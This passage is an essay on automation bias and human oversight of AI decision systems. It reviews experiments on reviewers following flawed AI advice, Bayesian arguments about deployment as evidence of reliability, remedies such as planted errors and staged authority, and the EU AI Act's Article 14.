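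Horowitz and Kahn also measured participants' background in AI. Familiarity meant having heard about AI from friends, the news or elsewhere. Experience meant having written code or used AI applications. They tested knowledge with two quiz questions. The table shows the predicted chance that someone changed their answer after a suggestion from the AI.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
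|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. But changing an answer is only a mistake if the first answer was right. Their better evidence comes from participants who did badly during practice. Among changes that affected whether these participants were right, the share that corrected an error rose from about 50%, where following the AI did as much harm as good, to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

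The improvement appeared only at the highest levels of AI background, which few participants reached. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 people answered both quiz questions fully. Participants also had little basis for checking the AI, since they correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft. The researchers measured background without changing it, so the improvement may come from people who study AI being more careful to begin with.

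Experience of the job itself helps more clearly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results:

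| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI was right, so testing them only on correct suggestions would not have shown the value of experience. Experience helped when the AI was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. The AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is also higher than a hospital would knowingly accept, and radiologists who saw errors less often might be even less prepared for them.

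Krügel and colleagues suggest digital literacy as a remedy for misplaced trust in AI. A trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 shows that it does not fully prevent such trust. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in how language models work and in evaluating their output, diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the patients.

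Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the planted errors didn't affect scores on the three patients whose advice was sound, they must have lowered scores on the others by about 28 points. All the doctors in the trial had been trained, and the training may have prevented worse mistakes. The trial also had no doctors working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

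*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is another large experiment on checking AI, but it involved less specialised work. Its 2,784 participants reviewed figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures, copying the kinds of mistake that language models make on this task. Reviewers caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Most moral errors are probably closer to the last kind, because the output looks normal and the mistake lies in how the system applied a rule.

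These studies may exaggerate automation bias among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for the bias came from experiments with online workers, who have little stake in tasks such as predicting reoffending. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs. The Wisconsin judge who mostly ignored risk scores fits this pattern, but the radiologists do not.

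Knowing the job well makes reviewers more accurate, and knowing a great deal about AI may also help. But having merely heard a lot about AI seems to make people more willing to follow it without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

### Checking some people's cases more closely than others

A reviewer who often overrules a machine may still be a poor check on it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But in the second experiment, they were more inclined to follow either adviser when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

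A third experiment, with civil servants, found no such selective use of advice. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, the officials were cautious because they had learned about a failure, not because they had used algorithms for longer.

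Officials may also follow advice mainly when it agrees with them. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports that public servants who deal directly with citizens trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. This is sensible if their judgment is good, but it means they check the AI's recommendations least closely when they make the same mistakes it does.

The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination, but replacing the discriminatory system with the fairer one reduced gender bias.

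### How a familiar system could escape correction

These findings suggest how a bad system could become established. As people grow familiar with it, they accept it more and therefore check it less, so fewer of its errors come to light. The system then appears more reliable than it is, so people keep accepting it.

The evidence that familiarity raises acceptance is mixed. Kramer's participants favoured computers more when told that they were already in use, but not when also told that nobody knew how well they worked. Americans grew more worried about AI as it spread, and Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits after the state introduced risk scores. Familiarity probably raises acceptance only when people assume a system works and hear nothing to the contrary.

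The evidence that acceptance reduces checking is better, though little of it is causal. About 1,200 of Beck and colleagues' reviewers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those who were more favourable to AI missed more errors, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers did not manipulate these attitudes, so another trait could explain both the attitudes and the missed errors. Favouring AI in general also differs from accepting a particular system.

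Software developers describe something similar in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who use AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer and ask permission for some of their actions. One developer worried about these requests at first but relaxed as similar ones kept coming. Another often approved them without much thought when in a hurry. But 70.1% of survey respondents said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky, so familiarity may mostly affect routine decisions.

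Users can approve fewer of an agent's individual steps without reducing their oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. These users may have learned which actions need watching, which would be a good use of experience if the dangerous errors are the ones they can see.

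Horowitz (2026), writing about AI and nuclear weapons, expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. His experiment with Kahn supports this for people who learn far more than average, but among people who know almost nothing about AI, a little more familiarity was associated with more reliance on it.

People who check AI's work less will, almost by definition, miss more of the errors that only checking reveals. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people supervised AI agents whose work was correct, visibly broken or wrong in ways that did not show. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent ones, and remained confident. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), some experienced programmers assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests, a shortcut that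 lets silent errors through.

No study has followed a system for long enough to show that hidden errors keep acceptance high, but a hypothetical example shows how they could. Suppose a system errs in 8% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Its recorded error rate is 6.4%. If reviewers come to trust it and catch only 40%, the recorded rate falls to 3.2%. The system seems to make half as many errors although it has not changed, and the share of cases with an uncaught error has tripled, from 1.6% to 4.8%. If people working alone err in 6% of cases, the system now appears more accurate than they are, even though its true error rate is higher.

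This happens only if most errors go unnoticed without a reviewer. If nine in ten were obvious without one, the same decline in checking would lower the recorded error rate only from 7.8% to 7.5%. Driverless cars that stall at junctions will get a bad reputation however much people like them, but an unfair ranking of patients for kidney transplants may go unnoticed.

The process can also run in reverse. A public error lowers acceptance, so people check more closely and find more errors. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. But scandals don't reliably start this process. Robodebt's recipients noticed its errors quickly, yet the government relied on the scheme for years.

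### The cost of refusing a better system

Warnings about misplaced acceptance can do harm if they lead people to refuse a system that is better than humans. A patient's death is equally bad whether the doctor ignored good advice or followed bad advice. In the earlier invented example, every 100 cases that people kept from the little-known system B led to two extra errors.

Human oversight can also waste a good system's advantage. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 generalists and emergency doctors, half of whom could consult a language model while diagnosing written cases. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

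The doctors may have ignored good answers, or they may have prompted the model less well than the researchers, who wrote its instructions when they tested it alone. Either way, leaving the final decision to a human gave up most of the possible gain. The cases were tidy written summaries, though, and a model that does well on those may do worse with a patient who leaves out the important symptom.

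This objection is a good reason to compare systems with the people they would replace, and to delegate more decisions when the system does better. It does not justify relying on familiarity, which would have led people to choose the worse system in the invented example. A higher score also does not establish whether a system applies acceptable values.

### When wide use is good evidence

Familiarity can be a sensible guide if hospitals and other users reject bad systems more often than good ones. Suppose that half of all candidate systems are reliable, and that 90% of the reliable ones and 30% of the unreliable ones reach deployment. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a deployed system is reliable is then 90 / (90 + 30), or 0.75. If 80% of the unreliable ones reach deployment, the probability is 90 / (90 + 80), or 0.53, barely above the initial 0.5.

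| Unreliable systems that reach deployment | Probability that a deployed system is reliable |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.50 |

A system's deployment is evidence that it is reliable only to the extent that reliable systems are more likely to be deployed than unreliable ones. Public familiarity with the system doesn't change this. The chance that a deployed system is reliable also depends on how many of the candidates are reliable. If only one in five is, and screening passes about 90% of the reliable systems and stops 70% of the unreliable ones, a deployed system has a 0.43 chance of being reliable.

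Adoption by a second hospital adds evidence only if that hospital did its own checks. If each hospital's check is independent and passes 90% of reliable systems and 30% of unreliable ones, the second pass raises the probability that the system is reliable from 0.75 to 0.90. If the second hospital copied the first, the probability stays at 0.75. People who prefer to follow earlier users, as in the maze and stock-price experiments, usually can't tell whether those users checked for themselves.

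Similarly, long use is evidence of reliability only if operators withdraw unreliable systems more often than reliable ones. Suppose that a system that passed the weak gate has a 0.53 chance of being reliable, and that each year operators withdraw 20% of unreliable systems and 5% of reliable ones. A system that survives for five years then has a 0.73 chance of being reliable. But if nobody notices the errors and operators withdraw both kinds equally often, the chance stays at 0.53 however long the system survives. Reduced checking therefore weakens the evidence that would otherwise make familiarity a reasonable guide.

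### Making acceptance follow the record

Publishing error rates is the simplest remedy, but the presentation matters. Bigman and Gray's participants responded strongly to the computer's success rate when they saw the doctor's beside it, and not at all when they judged the computer alone. A published error rate should therefore appear beside the rate for the people who would otherwise decide. It should also come from an independently checked sample of cases, since reviewers will report fewer errors when they stop looking for them.

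General assurances have much less effect. Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still in testing. The first description made people only about two percentage points more likely to change their answer. People with little trust in AI paid it less attention than people with more.

Independent testing before deployment can help even people who never read the results. In the Bayes example, tests that cut the share of unreliable systems that are deployed from 80% to 30% would raise a deployed system's chance of being reliable from 0.53 to 0.75. Testing can also show whether a system improves decisions. The Wisconsin trial found that the risk score did not improve the judge's. Testing is less useful for questions of values, such as how much a kidney patient's age should count.

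When authority is granted in stages, a system first gives advice, then decides cases that a person reviews, and finally decides some cases alone. The record from each stage can justify moving to the next. If a system makes no errors in 300 independently checked cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%. Measuring the risk of rare disasters takes far more evidence, because a driverless fleet no safer than human drivers could easily cover tens of millions of miles without a fatal crash.

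Stages can also make reviewers complacent. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, much as hospital staff would during a successful pilot. Whether a good start causes complacency is uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that early interactions strongly shape later behaviour, but Beck's reviewers did no better or worse after three wrong suggestions than after three right ones. Landes and colleagues also found that a chatbot's absurd record hardly reduced the influence of its advice. It would be safer to move a system to the next stage based on its checked error rate than on how long it has run or how rarely reviewers have overruled it.

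Planting errors in an AI's output tests how well people review it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a trial in which experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. Even experts who recognised an error rarely changed their own rating, so a test should record both whether reviewers notice an error and whether they act on it.

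At the same rates, reviewers checking a fairly reliable system, one that errs in 50 of 1,000 cases, would catch 22 of the errors and raise 95 false alarms. About four in five of their objections would be mistaken, and they might reasonably conclude that objecting is a waste of time. Planting errors would give them more real mistakes to find. The planted errors should include misapplied rules as well as typing errors, because Beck's reviewers were much worse at finding misapplied rules. Somebody must also remove the planted errors before they affect anyone.

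Paying reviewers more for accuracy may not help. Beck and colleagues offered half of their reviewers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. This had no clear effect, though a larger or more attainable bonus might have worked. Making corrections easier had mixed results. Reviewers who had to supply the right figure when they rejected a wrong one let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

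A right to contest decisions brings in people who have a strong reason to look for errors, and they find some that reviewers miss. But a patient who never receives a kidney offer may not know there is anything to contest. Appeals also correct a system only if someone collects and publishes the results, which did not happen with Robodebt.

There is little direct evidence that any of these remedies makes public acceptance follow reliability. Comparative error rates have the strongest support, because Bigman and Gray tested them on a moral decision. The case for testing before deployment rests on the arithmetic, and holds only if the testers can tell good systems from bad and have the power to stop the bad ones.

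### Article 14 and its critics

European law relies heavily on human overseers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, welfare and the courts, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

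These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 remains law, but developers of most high-risk systems do not yet have to comply with it.

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The doctors in Pakistan had studied how to evaluate AI output and still did worse when it contained errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and air-defence systems, and recommends changes to design and working procedures as well as training.

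In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them, and that the policies also lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. A government can defend a bad system by pointing to the official who signs off its decisions, and the seller and the agency can both blame that official when something goes wrong.

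Green would put the burden on institutions. An agency would first have to show that using an algorithm was appropriate and that evidence supported its plans for human oversight. The public would then review this case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. In terms of the Bayes example, this would strengthen the gate instead of relying on someone to catch errors after it.

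Walter (2023) argued similarly, about a draft of the AI Act, that human overseers should be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for compulsory testing and gave the death of Elaine Herzberg as an example of what can go wrong. The Uber car that hit her had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and it alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive operator to respond.

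An overseer also needs the power to act. TechDispatch (2025), a data protection briefing, disputes several common assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and the means to override the system. An official who must clear 100 cases an hour and needs a manager's permission to reject the computer's answer has little power to act, but still satisfies a rule that requires only a human in the loop.

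The evidence supports much of Green's criticism, but it also shows that human overseers can help. Beck's reviewers caught most of the simpler errors, and the Wisconsin judge did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Oversight may also have purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. Someone refused parole may reasonably want a person to hear their case and answer for the decision, even if that person rarely changes it. This is a reason to keep people involved, though it does little to justify approving a system that would be unsafe without them.

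### Whether acceptance amounts to consent

Governments and companies often treat public acceptance of an AI system as permission to use it. That permission is weak if acceptance does not depend on the system's reliability. People who would accept a system just as readily if it made twice as many mistakes have not agreed to its error rate. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an operation without hearing the risks has not given informed consent.

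People consent to many things, however, without knowing the figures. Few airline passengers know the crash rate, yet they board willingly. They can reasonably leave the figures to regulators and investigators who ground unsafe aircraft. Their acceptance depends indirectly on reliability, because unsafe airlines would stop flying or make the news. Familiarity with an AI system could support consent in the same way, but only if somebody equally competent is checking the system and will withdraw it if it fails. Where the gate lets through 80% of unreliable systems, people who rely on the gate are mistaken about how well it protects them.

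A company can also gain public acceptance for a system that hasn't earned it. Everett and colleagues stress that people often form their impressions of a system from very limited information. If advertising and free trials are enough to win people over, their approval reflects the marketing more than the system's merit.

Refusing to delegate a decision to AI needs less justification than delegating it. More than a quarter of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the doctor over a computer that made far fewer bad decisions, and a patient may do so for any reason or none. But a patient who accepts the computer cannot accept it for anyone else. Robotaxi passengers can accept the risk of a crash for themselves but not for the cyclist in the next lane, and a majority's comfort with risk scores does not establish the defendant's consent. Decisions that put other people at risk need public authorisation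 and safeguards for those people, and familiarity alone provides neither.

A vote or public consultation comes closer to consent if people first learn how often the system errs, how often humans err at the same job, who suffers from the errors and what values the system applies. They should also be able to reverse their decision, which is difficult once an agency has dismissed the staff who used to do the job. San Francisco could test whether such information changes people's views by polling residents about robotaxis, showing them the crash rates of each company and of human drivers, and polling them again. If many people changed their answer, the first poll would have been a poor guide to what they were willing to permit.
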